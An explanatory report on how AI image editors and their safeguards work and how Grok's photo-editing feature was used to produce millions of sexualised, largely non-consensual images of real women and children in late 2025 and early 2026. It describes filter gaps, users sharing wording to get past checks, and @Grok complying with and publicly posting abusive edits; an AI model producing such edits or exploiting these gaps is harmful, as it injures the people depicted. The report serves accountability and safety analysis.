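# Abusive AI Edits of Real People's Photographs: How Safeguards and Pre-Release Testing Failed

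## What an image editor does and where its safeguards sit

An AI image editor takes a photograph and a written instruction and returns a changed photograph. Someone uploads a picture of a friend on a street in a red coat, types that the coat should be blue, and a few seconds later gets a picture of the same friend on the same street in a blue coat. Image generation differs in that the model makes a new picture from a written description alone. Both are now everyday products. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools.

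People also use editors to turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones, as users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, did on a large scale in December 2025 and January 2026. The terms for such pictures overlap. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means real or fabricated nude, sexual or intimate pictures of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a minor, including AI-made imagery where the law says so. *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026), a guide from the detection software supplier Safer by Thorn, explains that some AI-made CSAM shows wholly synthetic children, while some starts from harmless photographs of real ones. "Sexualised image" is a wider term than either and covers any picture that presents a person sexually, including in underwear or a bikini, though studies differ in what they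 count.

### From a description to a picture

Diffusion is the dominant method behind current image models. In training, engineers take a picture with its caption, mix random noise into it, and have a neural network estimate the noise they added. Hu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Editing on the Generative Manifold*, give the standard formula for the mixture, which amounts to this:

noisy picture = √α × original picture + √(1 − α) × random noise

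Here α ranges from nearly 1, where the image has almost no noise, to nearly 0, where it is almost all noise. After a very large number of such training examples, the network can estimate the noise at any level, using the caption as a clue.

To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and has the network remove a little of it at a time, with the user's description guiding each step. To strengthen this guidance, the software commonly has the network make two estimates, one with the description and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. Everything in the finished picture, including any faces, comes from the description, the random starting noise and the patterns the network learned in training.

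### What changes when a photograph goes in

The simplest way to edit with such a model is to start from the user's photograph with some noise mixed in. If α is 0.8, the photograph has a weight of about 0.89 and the noise about 0.45, so most of the original survives. If α is 0.1, the weights are about 0.32 and 0.95, and the model redraws nearly everything. Adding more noise gives the model more freedom to recolour the coat but preserves less of the friend's face.

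Current editors soften this compromise because developers train them on the task itself. The technical report *VIBE* (2026) describes the usual method. Developers take a finished text-to-image model and train it further on triplets, each containing an original picture, an instruction and the desired result. For VIBE they used about 15 million triplets. To give the model the photograph, the software can either stack a compressed version of it onto the noisy picture as extra channels, or cut it into tokens, the small units of data these models process, and add them to the model's input sequence. VIBE also runs the photograph and the instruction together through a vision-language model, a language model that accepts pictures, because a component that processes only the words "make the coat blue" cannot tell which part of the photograph is the coat.

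Developers want an edit to carry out the instruction and preserve the original, but these goals conflict. *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026) defines success as a balance between the two. An editor that returned the photograph unchanged would preserve the person perfectly but fail the task, so the benchmark *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) scores identity separately from how well the edit follows the instruction. The rubric in *From Plans to Pixels* (2026) gives the lowest of five marks to an edit that leaves the subject's core identity unrecognisable.

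Developers treat it as a defect when an edit changes a person's face, and they work to fix it. *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) presents a large set of training examples and compares it with an earlier set in which edits often changed faces. One edit in the earlier set altered a woman's apparent ethnicity. The earlier set scored 0.30 on a measure of facial consistency, and the new set scored 0.89.

A person's likeness is the set of features, mainly the face, by which others can recognise them in a picture. A model that generates images from text can produce a real person's likeness only if it learned that person's appearance in training or the description happens to capture it. An image editor gets the likeness from the photograph the user uploads and is meant to preserve it, whether the user asks for a blue coat or a sexualised image.

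The same model often both generates and edits images. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one system that does both, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced an image generator that could also transform pictures supplied as inputs. To switch from generating to editing, a user may only need to attach a file.

### One request through the whole system

The request for a blue coat passes through a set of safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document that accompanied a September 2026 release, describes most of them for one widely used editor.

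The earliest safeguard comes before training, when developers filter the pictures a model will learn from. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, published by Runway, which makes image and video models, lists several automated checks that keep sexual content involving minors or adults out of the company's training data. This filtering limits what the model can draw well, but it doesn't check the friend's photograph or the instruction. Ordinary beach and clothing pictures would also pass the filter, so the model can still learn what a bikini looks like.

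When the user signs in, the service can cap the number of edits, reserve a feature for certain users and suspend people who break the rules. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that build on its models, recommends attaching a stable identifier for each user to every image request, so that staff can trace repeated abuse to one person. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT users who try to find child abuse material get a warning and a 24-hour pause, and repeated violations can lead OpenAI to close the account. An account's history reveals patterns that a check on a single request would miss, but it doesn't record whether the friend agreed to the edit. A banned user may also come back under another name.

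The user then writes an instruction. In a chatbot, a language model usually receives the request first and sends it to the image model. Developers train the language model to decline some requests, and these responses are called trained refusals. A prompt filter separately checks the written instruction before the image model runs. "Make the coat blue" passes both safeguards. The language model can consider the earlier conversation, and also the photograph if the developer gives it access. A filter that processes only text cannot distinguish a photograph of a coat on a hanger from a photograph of a child wearing one.

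The image model behind these checks may not refuse any requests itself. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an openly available editor from the Chinese company Alibaba on their own machines. It returned a picture for all 5,940 test requests, including harmful ones, while Alibaba's hosted service blocked some of them. Anyone who downloads such a model therefore gets the editor without the hosted service's checks.

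The photograph goes through its own checks. One is hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of the upload and compares it with the fingerprints of known CSAM. The commonly used type, a perceptual hash, still matches after someone has resized or compressed the file, as OpenAI notes in its guide. But hash matching finds only images already on a list, so it misses both a holiday snapshot of a clothed child and an abusive image newly made from it.

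For new pictures, developers use classifiers, which are models that estimate how likely a picture is to contain content such as nudity or violence. A classifier that filters input images would score the photograph of the friend in the red coat near zero even if the user meant to undress her, because the photograph is harmless until it is edited. Coverage also has gaps. OpenAI's free moderation model accepts pictures, but its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so an image without text always scores zero in that category. The company offers approved organisations a separate classifier for CSAM.

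An abusive edit can combine an innocent photograph with an instruction that would be acceptable for another picture, so the obvious remedy is to check the two together. OpenAI lists combined analysis of image and prompt among its safeguards and uses a safety model that accepts both. However, Yang and colleagues found that whether the editors they tested allowed an edit still depended mostly on the words in the prompt.

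If no earlier check stops the request, the image model produces the picture with the blue coat, and an output filter checks it before the user gets it. This is the only check before delivery that can examine the result, so it can catch nudity that neither the request nor the original photograph indicated. From the finished picture alone, the filter cannot determine whether the person exists or agreed to the picture, and it can only estimate age. A woman in a bikini may be a swimwear model or a stranger whose office portrait somebody has altered. If the filter also had the original photograph, it could at least detect that her clothes had changed.

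Monitoring and removal take place after the picture is delivered. Companies scan what users post, people report pictures, and human reviewers decide what comes down. Who can notice an abusive picture depends on the access route, the place where a person uses the model. Strangers and the person in the photograph can both notice and report a public reply on X, Musk's social network. In a private chat or through a programming interface, usually only the company can notice. OpenAI also puts an invisible watermark and a record of origin into its pictures, which help others recognise them as AI-made but don't stop anyone from looking at them. The definition of NCII depends on consent, but none of the checks before removal receives any information about it. Removal is typically the first stage at which the friend herself can object, and by then other people may have seen the picture and saved copies.

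### Where to set the threshold

Filters of this kind usually return a score, and someone must decide how to act on it. OpenAI's moderation model scores each category from 0 to 1. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The model also returns a simple flag, but OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

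Suppose an editor receives a hypothetical 10,000 requests in a day, 100 abusive and 9,900 harmless, and its developer can set the threshold for blocking at any of three scores.

| Block at or above | Abusive requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that were abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 15 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 3 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 | 5% |

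Moving the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 stops 37 more abusive edits and blocks 1,881 more harmless ones. Blocking harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it gives a developer a commercial reason to keep the threshold high. At 4 billion images a week, wrongly blocking one request in a hundred would mean about 40 million refusals a week. Because abuse is rare in this example, most blocked requests are harmless at every setting.

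Testers usually report an allow rate, the share of test requests for which the system returns an edited picture. In the example, lowering the threshold cuts the allow rate from 40% to 3% for abusive requests and from 99% to 80% for harmless ones. Both rates are needed, because an editor that refused every request would score perfectly on abuse. An allow rate counts every returned picture, harmful or not, and Yang and colleagues point out that a system can accept a bad request and still return a harmless picture.

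A better filter can reduce false alarms without missing many more abusive images. OpenAI estimated that its newest CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images, Newsroom America reported, which would make each flag about twice as likely to be right. But Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that detection varied by race in the company's figures: the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other groups.

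Developers look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, in which, before or after release, testers deliberately try to make a system produce what it should not. Runway says it tests its models before launch "to the extent legally permissible". This limit restricts testing where possessing the output of a successful test could be a crime. Developers can also stage a rollout, opening a feature to more users or loosening its limits one step at a time and deciding at each step whether to continue. This lets staff adjust thresholds in response to real requests while few people are exposed.

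OpenAI's guide lists image editing among the products more exposed to abuse and suggests assessing risk before launch and again whenever a high-risk feature changes. Letting users of an image generator upload photographs is such a change, because staff will have tuned the existing filters on text-only requests.

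## How Grok's image editor was released and abused

xAI made such a change to Grok in about April 2025, when it let users of the chatbot's public account on X edit photographs as well as make pictures from text. The mass abuse began about eight months later. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which presents the results of an investigation under the country's federal privacy law, traces the releases that led up to it.

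### From text-only pictures to an edit button

xAI launched Grok in November 2023 and added image generation in August 2024. The pictures came from another company's model, and people could make them only through the chatbot built into X. The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* described the tool at the time as lacking most of the guardrails that had become standard in the industry. Paying subscribers, the only people with access, used it to fill X with offensive pictures of politicians and celebrities. Famous people were the obvious targets for a generator that worked from text alone.

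In December 2024 xAI switched to its own model, Aurora, and also began offering image generation in a separate Grok app and website. In March 2025 it extended the feature to @Grok, an account on X that replies when someone tags it in a thread. About a month later @Grok began editing images. Users could now reply to a stranger's photograph and get an edited version, so people who weren't famous could also become targets.

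xAI replaced Aurora with a new model, Grok Imagine, in July 2025. According to the Commissioner's findings, it was better at editing and particularly at keeping the face in the edited picture true to the original. By the ordinary standards of the field this was progress. It also made a sexualised edit easier to recognise as a picture of a particular woman. In August xAI added a "Spicy" mode for adult content, including full nudity, to its website, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms.

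On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures posted by other people. Clicking it opened the Grok website, where the user could edit the picture and then download the result or post it on X. Users could therefore edit a stranger's photograph without having to save it and upload it again.

### Three routes to the same model

By then people could reach Grok Imagine through three access routes with confusingly similar names.

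| Access route | Operator | How a person uses it | Who sees the result by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok | xAI | Tags the account in a thread on X | Anyone who can see the thread |
| Grok on X | X Corp. | Opens the chatbot inside X | The user |
| Standalone Grok | xAI | Opens the app or the website grok.com | The user |

Only @Grok publishes its pictures by default. With the other two, outsiders see a picture only if the user shares a link to it or posts it. The "Edit Image" button appeared on X but led to Standalone Grok, so its results stayed private until the user posted them.

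X Corp., which runs the social network, and xAI have belonged to the same holding company since March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became the parent of that holding company in February 2026, and xAI has since taken the name SpaceXAI.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, contrast @Grok with the older way of making fake sexual pictures of a real person. Someone had to find a capable tool, usually a dedicated "nudifier" app or website, obtain and upload photographs of the target, generate the picture in private, and then distribute it somewhere else. Each step took effort, and the gap between making a picture and publishing it gave people a chance to stop. On X, the tool and the photograph were already in the same place, and @Grok posted the picture publicly in its reply, so one short public message replaced all four steps.

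### The course of the abuse

Users had been asking @Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025. AI Forensics reports that such requests escalated throughout December. On 28 December, the @Grok account posted an apology for producing a picture of two girls, apparently between 12 and 16 years old, in sexualised clothing. X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it started its crisis protocol the same day.

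The number of pictures then rose steeply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), an analysis for The New York Times, found that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before 31 December, or about 35,000 a day. From 31 December to 8 January, also nine days, it posted more than 4.4 million, or about 490,000 a day. These totals include all kinds of pictures, a large share of which were sexual.

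Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph her fiancé had taken of her in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She told Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) that she thought little of it because she assumed the chatbot would not comply. Pictures of her nearly naked soon spread across X. When she protested, more users asked for explicit versions, according to the news site Bizz Buzz, which retold the interview.

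Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, told Fortune that users were turning pictures from her X profile into sexualised ones, including some that she said depicted her as a minor. One showed her wearing only a piece of floss, with her toddler's actual backpack in the background. Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*, reports that St. Clair, like Yukari, attracted more of these images by speaking out.

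Some of the targets were children. *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics (Bouchaud, 2026), describes teenagers, most of them apparently girls, who posted pictures of themselves and asked @Grok for harmless edits, such as turning them into ballerinas. Other users then joined the threads. In one, they asked for degrading and sexual changes to the girl's picture, and @Grok made all of them. Bouchaud also found edited pictures of children who looked younger than five.

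On 2 January, Reuters journalists counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis among the public requests to Grok over ten minutes, the German broadcaster DW reported. The next day, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined @Grok's posts over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and still found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

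The Associated Press (2026) reported that by 6 January Britain's technology minister had demanded urgent action from X, and the European Union's executive had denounced Grok. That same day, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. The publication Indicator counted at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's features and user numbers that Musk published or reshared on 7 and 8 January. X began restricting @Grok's image tools on 8 January.

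The companies and outside researchers disagree about how much skill the abuse required. xAI and X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "adversarial users" had deliberately bypassed the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. AI Forensics says that simple, direct requests were enough. Both can be true of different users, but the most prominent words in the requests that Bouchaud collected were plain terms for clothes and for putting them on or taking them off, which suggests that these users didn't have to disguise their requests.

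### Why the surge came in late December

@Grok had been editing photographs since the spring, so editing alone cannot explain a fourteenfold jump at the end of the year. No study has separated the possible causes, but a change made months before the jump is unlikely to have triggered it.

Grok's images of real people began to resemble them more closely in July. This probably made abuse more appealing and more harmful, since a picture that doesn't look like its target is of little use for humiliating her, but the improvement had already been in place for five months. @Grok had been posting images in public replies for even longer. Each successful edit showed everyone in the thread what @Grok would do and how to ask for it, and anyone could try it immediately for free, whereas the usual undressing apps charge money, as TechSpot pointed out.

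There is good evidence that users copied one another. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a nonprofit that investigates online abuse, found in *Grok'd* that more than half of the requests it had collected shared similar or repeated wording, including dozens of near-identical requests that people seemed to have copied and pasted. The Guardian reported on roughly 500 posts, gathered by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, in which users coached one another on wording and suggested further changes to Grok's pictures. About 8,500 different users requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, which makes it unlikely that the repetition came only from a few people sending the same message many times.

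Imitation helps to explain how fast the trend grew once it had started. The "Edit Image" button is an obvious possible trigger. It appeared within a week of the surge, and xAI and X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the abuse came in the following days, as more people used the feature. But the button led to private results on grok.com, while the Commissioner found that the concerns arose mainly from @Grok's public replies, which users could get without the button. The button's main effect may have been to make millions of users aware that they could edit other people's photographs, since it appeared on every picture.

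Musk's own posts best match the timing of the surge in interest. On 31 December, the day Conger and colleagues say interest exploded, he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. He also reposted bikini pictures of other people, including Bill Gates, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Musk, who owns the network, thereby advertised the feature to a very large audience and treated this use of it as a joke.

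The growth had started before his posts, however. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a study by a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, dates the start to 29 December and gives a total of 4.6 million images from then until 8 January. Subtracting the newspaper's 4.4 million for the period from 31 December leaves about 200,000 for the 29th and 30th. That suggests about 16,000 images a day up to 28 December, 100,000 a day for the next two days and 490,000 a day after that. The subtraction is rough, because both totals are rounded and the two teams may have counted slightly different things. It still suggests that the volume was already growing quickly when Musk joined in, and then grew about fivefold. New Year's Eve may have contributed too, because many people post photographs of themselves that night.

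The most likely explanation is that @Grok could have been used for this kind of abuse since the summer, and that a burst of attention in the last week of December set it off. The button and the growing popularity of such requests came first, and Musk's posts enlarged the audience. Complaints and news reports probably drew in still more people, as Yukari and St. Clair found. Daily request counts for each access route could be used to test this explanation, but those records belong to xAI and X.

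### How three teams counted the images

Three teams analysed images from these weeks. All three used AI models to sort the pictures, because hundreds of thousands were too many to review by hand, but they asked the models different questions.

| Study | Period | Images examined | What the team counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, drawn at random from 4.6 million | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | About 3 million |
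| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate used the broadest definition of a sexualised image. It included any picture that looked like a photograph and showed sexual fluids, a person in a sexual position, angle or situation, or a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. An AI tool applied this definition and scored 95% on F1, a measure of accuracy that combines false alarms and misses. To find children, researchers used an AI-assisted search, then checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18. They found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, from which they estimated a total of about 23,000.

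Conger and colleagues took their total of 4.4 million from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two models over the 525,000 images, one to identify pictures containing women and the other to identify sexual pictures. Journalists then checked a selection by hand. The article calls the result conservative but gives no error rate and does not define "sexual". It also applies a share measured over seven days to a nine-day total, which works only if the pictures from 31 December and 8 January resembled the rest.

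For AI Forensics, Bouchaud used a small version of Google's Gemini model to label whether each picture showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they wore minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire. A manual check of 100 images agreed with the model's proportions, though a sample that small can be off by about ten percentage points either way. Bouchaud collected the images without filtering for content but describes the collection as incomplete and does not use it to estimate a total.

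The model classified 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample, or about 400, as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever the person was wearing. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found that 30, or 0.15% of the sample, showed girls or young women in minimal attire. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, 0.5% of the images showed sexualised children. The two studies covered different days and used different criteria, and both relied on ages guessed from pictures that Grok had altered or generated.

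### From 12,995 images to three million

The Center's headline number comes from a short calculation. Its AI tool classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images as sexualised:

share = 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 0.64975

The researchers then applied this share to all the images that Grok had posted in the eleven days. They give this total as 4.6 million, and their published results imply a more exact figure of about 4.62 million:

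estimate = 0.64975 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.00 million

Each image in the sample therefore represents about 231 images on X. The estimate averages about 190 sexualised images a minute over the eleven days. Scaling up the 101 images of children in the same way gives an estimate of about 23,000, or one every 41 seconds.

With a random sample of 20,000 images, chance adds little error to the Center's main estimate. The share in a sample that size would usually be within about 0.7 percentage points of the true share, or about 30,000 images in three million. The estimate for children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 images in the sample. Chance could easily have produced 81 or 121 instead, so the plausible range is about 19,000 to 28,000 images.

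Mistakes by the classifier can affect the estimate more than chance does. An F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged images that belong in the category, with recall, the share of all images in the category that the tool flags. If the tool's precision were 92% and its recall 98%, it would have flagged too many images, and the true total would be about 2.8 million. If the two figures were reversed, it would have flagged too few, and the true total would be about 3.2 million. Both cases give an F1 score of about 95%, so the score doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low. In either case, the total is close to three million under the Center's definition.

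### Why the totals differ

The Center's total is about 1.2 million higher than the newspaper's, and differences in scope account for more than half of that gap. Only the Center counted 29 and 30 December, which added roughly 0.1 million to its total. The newspaper also counted only women. If women made up 81% of the people in the Center's sexualised images, as they did among the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, everyone else accounts for about another 0.5 million.

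The remaining 0.5 million or so probably comes from differences in definitions and from conservative classifiers. The Center counted any photorealistic picture of someone in swimwear, even in an ordinary pose on a beach. A model that judges whether a picture is sexual could label many of these as not sexual. Conger and colleagues also presented their 41% as a minimum.

Musk does not regard the Center as neutral, so it matters that a separate team, using its own data and models, also arrived at well over a million sexualised images. He sued the Center in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the newspaper published its analysis. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though a video is a different unit from a picture.

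Fontana and colleagues found a far smaller share using a stricter definition. They studied 50,041 public conversations in which @Grok had produced an image between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and counted only those in which the user explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok complied. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations. A human reviewer rejected 42% of these and confirmed 1,526, about 3% of all those studied. X had restricted the feature by then, so the drop from 65% to 3% reflects both the restrictions and the stricter definition.

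### What the counts cannot show

None of the three winter counts measured consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not collect the requests or the original photographs, so its count of three million images may include pictures that people made of themselves and pictures that were sexualised before Grok edited them. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would also be counted if it looked like a photograph.

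Studies of the requests suggest that consent was uncommon. Nearly three-quarters of the roughly 500 posts from the Trinity College researcher were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, The Guardian reported. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and found that 95% were replies, of which 97.5% came from someone other than the original poster. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for images, but the rest included ordinary questions, so these reply figures describe how people used @Grok in general.

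Fontana and colleagues came closer by checking how users referred to the person in the picture. In 57 of their 1,526 confirmed cases the user claimed to be that person, and in the other 1,469 the user referred to someone else, so most of the requests were probably non-consensual. But a user who writes "me" may be posting a stranger's photograph, and one who writes "her" may have the woman's permission.

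A finished picture also doesn't show whether the person in it exists. The Center's researchers counted people who looked photographic and could not separate edits from invented pictures, so some of those people may have come from a written description alone. Bouchaud's model recognised a public figure in 6% of images, but it cannot distinguish a private person it has never encountered from an invented one. Fontana and colleagues' annotators could often see the original photograph, but even they sometimes disagreed about whether it showed a real person, or whether the original and the output showed the same person. For the same reasons, nobody knows how many individuals the three million images depict, and one woman could appear in hundreds of them.

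Deletion is another source of uncertainty. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the media for 1,436 of the conversations they collected, and users or X may have removed some of it because it was abusive. Other images stayed online, where they could keep spreading. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Some images also remained available at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone.

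All three teams counted only images that had appeared on X, so the largest gap in their counts is what people made in Standalone Grok or Grok on X and kept private or shared elsewhere. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. This content was far more explicit than what @Grok posted in public, though the conversations may not be typical of private use. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked xAI how many harmful or non-consensual images Standalone Grok had produced, xAI said it had no reliable way to tell.

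## Why protections for invented images fail people in photographs

The Center for Countering Digital Hate could not tell which of Grok's three million sexualised images showed real people, and most safeguards around image tools can't distinguish real people from invented ones either. This weakness is tolerable when a model works only from text, because it can then depict relatively few real people, but it leaves almost everyone unprotected against edits of their photographs.

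### Whom a model can depict

A text-to-image model can depict a real person only if it was trained on enough pictures of them, as Bariach, Hogan and McBride explain in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024). The user also needs a way to ask for that person, usually a name that appeared in the captions. Taylor Swift meets both conditions, but a dental nurse with forty photographs online almost certainly meets neither, so a user who types her name gets an invented woman.

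Blocking names is therefore largely effective in a generator. A developer can list the politicians, actors and singers its model has learned, and have the prompt filter refuse sexual requests, or all requests, that mention them. Companies differ in how much they block. The Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, asked six generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok had hardly any limits, ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the figures, and OpenAI's video app Sora was highly restrictive, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*.

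Private people do appear in training data. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits cited a study that found 102 million images of real people in one popular training set, even after attempts to clean it. The coalition argued that this makes a generator more likely to reproduce one of them. That can happen, but a user who wants a picture of a particular neighbour can't rely on the generator to produce her likeness. A determined user could also fine-tune an openly available model on a few dozen photographs of her, which takes time and some skill.

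An editor removes these obstacles. The photograph supplies the likeness, so the instruction doesn't need a name, and checking against a list of names won't catch an instruction without one. Anyone whose picture is on somebody else's phone can become a target.

A picture of an invented adult in a bikini breaks few rules and harms nobody identifiable, but the same picture made from a stranger's photograph can be abuse. A filter tuned to block nudity from a generator will let both through.

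### Four earlier cases

The best-known case before Grok's surge involved only generating images, not editing photographs. In January 2024, sexual images of Taylor Swift spread across X, and one post reportedly drew more than 47 million views. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the images to the message board 4chan and a channel on the messaging app Telegram, where people made pictures of celebrities with Microsoft Designer, a text-to-image tool. Microsoft's code of conduct already prohibited such content, but the tool's filters failed to block the requests.

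SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Microsoft responded by strengthening its filtering of text prompts. VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI* said the aim was to prevent more explicit images that resemble celebrities. X blocked searches for Swift's name for two days. These measures suited the case because a user had to ask for Swift in words to get a picture of her. They would do much less for a private person whose photograph is uploaded to an editor. A stricter text filter might catch an openly sexual instruction, but it could not identify the person in the photograph, and a request for swimwear might look harmless.

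The next case involved editing photographs. In May 2025 an investigative report showed that @Grok was complying with requests to undress people in photographs and posting the results publicly. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos* reports that the chatbot then began to refuse similar requests. This fix could have protected private people, since it depended on the requested edit and not on who was in the picture. But it didn't cover the requests of late December. One possible reason is that training a chatbot to refuse requests to remove clothes may not make it refuse requests to replace them with something smaller.

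Another failure in generation came in August 2025, with Grok Imagine's new video tool. *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (The Verge, 2025) describes how a journalist asked the app for an ordinary picture of Swift at a music festival and got more than 30, some already showing her in revealing clothes. The app returned blank squares when the journalist asked outright for nude pictures, but that check did not carry over to video. When the journalist picked one of the clothed pictures and chose the "spicy" setting, the app turned it into a video in which Swift tore off her clothes.

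The Verge found that the "spicy" setting would not sexualise pictures of children, so xAI had evidently given the video tool some way to act on what a picture showed. In a test on 11 August, the Consumer Federation of America coalition found that the app did not offer "spicy" for uploaded photographs but still made nude videos from pictures that Grok had generated. xAI had thus made nearly the opposite choice from Microsoft, giving some protection to private people whose photographs were uploaded but very little to celebrities whose likeness the model could generate without a photograph.

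The coalition warned that xAI could remove the limit on real photographs "at any moment", and that this would release large numbers of non-consensual images. Such images did appear in large numbers, but mainly through @Grok, which could produce them without the "spicy" setting. Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, contrasted the "friction for using real photos" in the August app with an account that would undress anyone in a public feed. The app's limit did not protect people whose photographs could be edited through @Grok.

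By late 2025, users of Google's and OpenAI's chatbots were also making revealing edits of real women. A letter from eight US senators (2026) to six technology companies summarises a WIRED magazine article about this. Users had the chatbots edit photographs of fully clothed women to show them in bikinis, and exchanged tips for getting past the filters. On the discussion site Reddit, one user asked for a bikini version of a photograph of a woman in a sari, and another promptly supplied it. Reddit later removed the community where this happened, but that did not change the chatbots, so people who had already learned the method could still use it on photographs of women.

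Google's and OpenAI's tools had no "spicy" setting for images and no account that posted edits in other people's threads. xAI's permissive attitude therefore does not fully explain the problem, although the public replies and the scale of December's abuse were unique to Grok.

### What "pornographic" left out

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which dates from January 2025, prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". During the surge, as Conger and colleagues reported, users asked Grok to remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis and pose them in sexual positions. A nude edit plainly breaks the rule. A sexual pose may break it, depending on what "pornographic" means. An edit that puts a colleague in a bikini and leaves the rest of her photograph alone probably doesn't, because most people would not call a woman in a bikini pornography. Yet this was one of the commonest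 kinds of picture in the surge.

A rule against pornography applies only if the finished picture is explicit enough, but the woman in an edited photograph is harmed because somebody changed it without her consent. Any definition of pornography that excludes innocent bikini pictures on a swimwear label's website will also exclude a photograph of a colleague edited to show her in a bikini.

The same xAI policy also prohibited violations of privacy and the sexualisation of children, whether or not the picture was pornographic. The company could have treated a bikini edit of a stranger as a breach of her privacy. But the privacy clause is so broad that it gives little help to engineers deciding which pictures a filter should block, whereas "pornographic" matches the nudity and sexual-content scores that ordinary classifiers return.

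The policy also placed responsibility on the user. *Invisible No More* (2026), a study of chatbots and violence against women and girls by McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, examined chatbot companies' published rules. It criticises xAI for prohibiting harassment without explaining how its model would identify or block a harassing request, which treats a product failure as customer misuse. xAI and X Corp. likewise argued to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The Commissioner disagreed because the companies had built and hosted the tool and offered it commercially.

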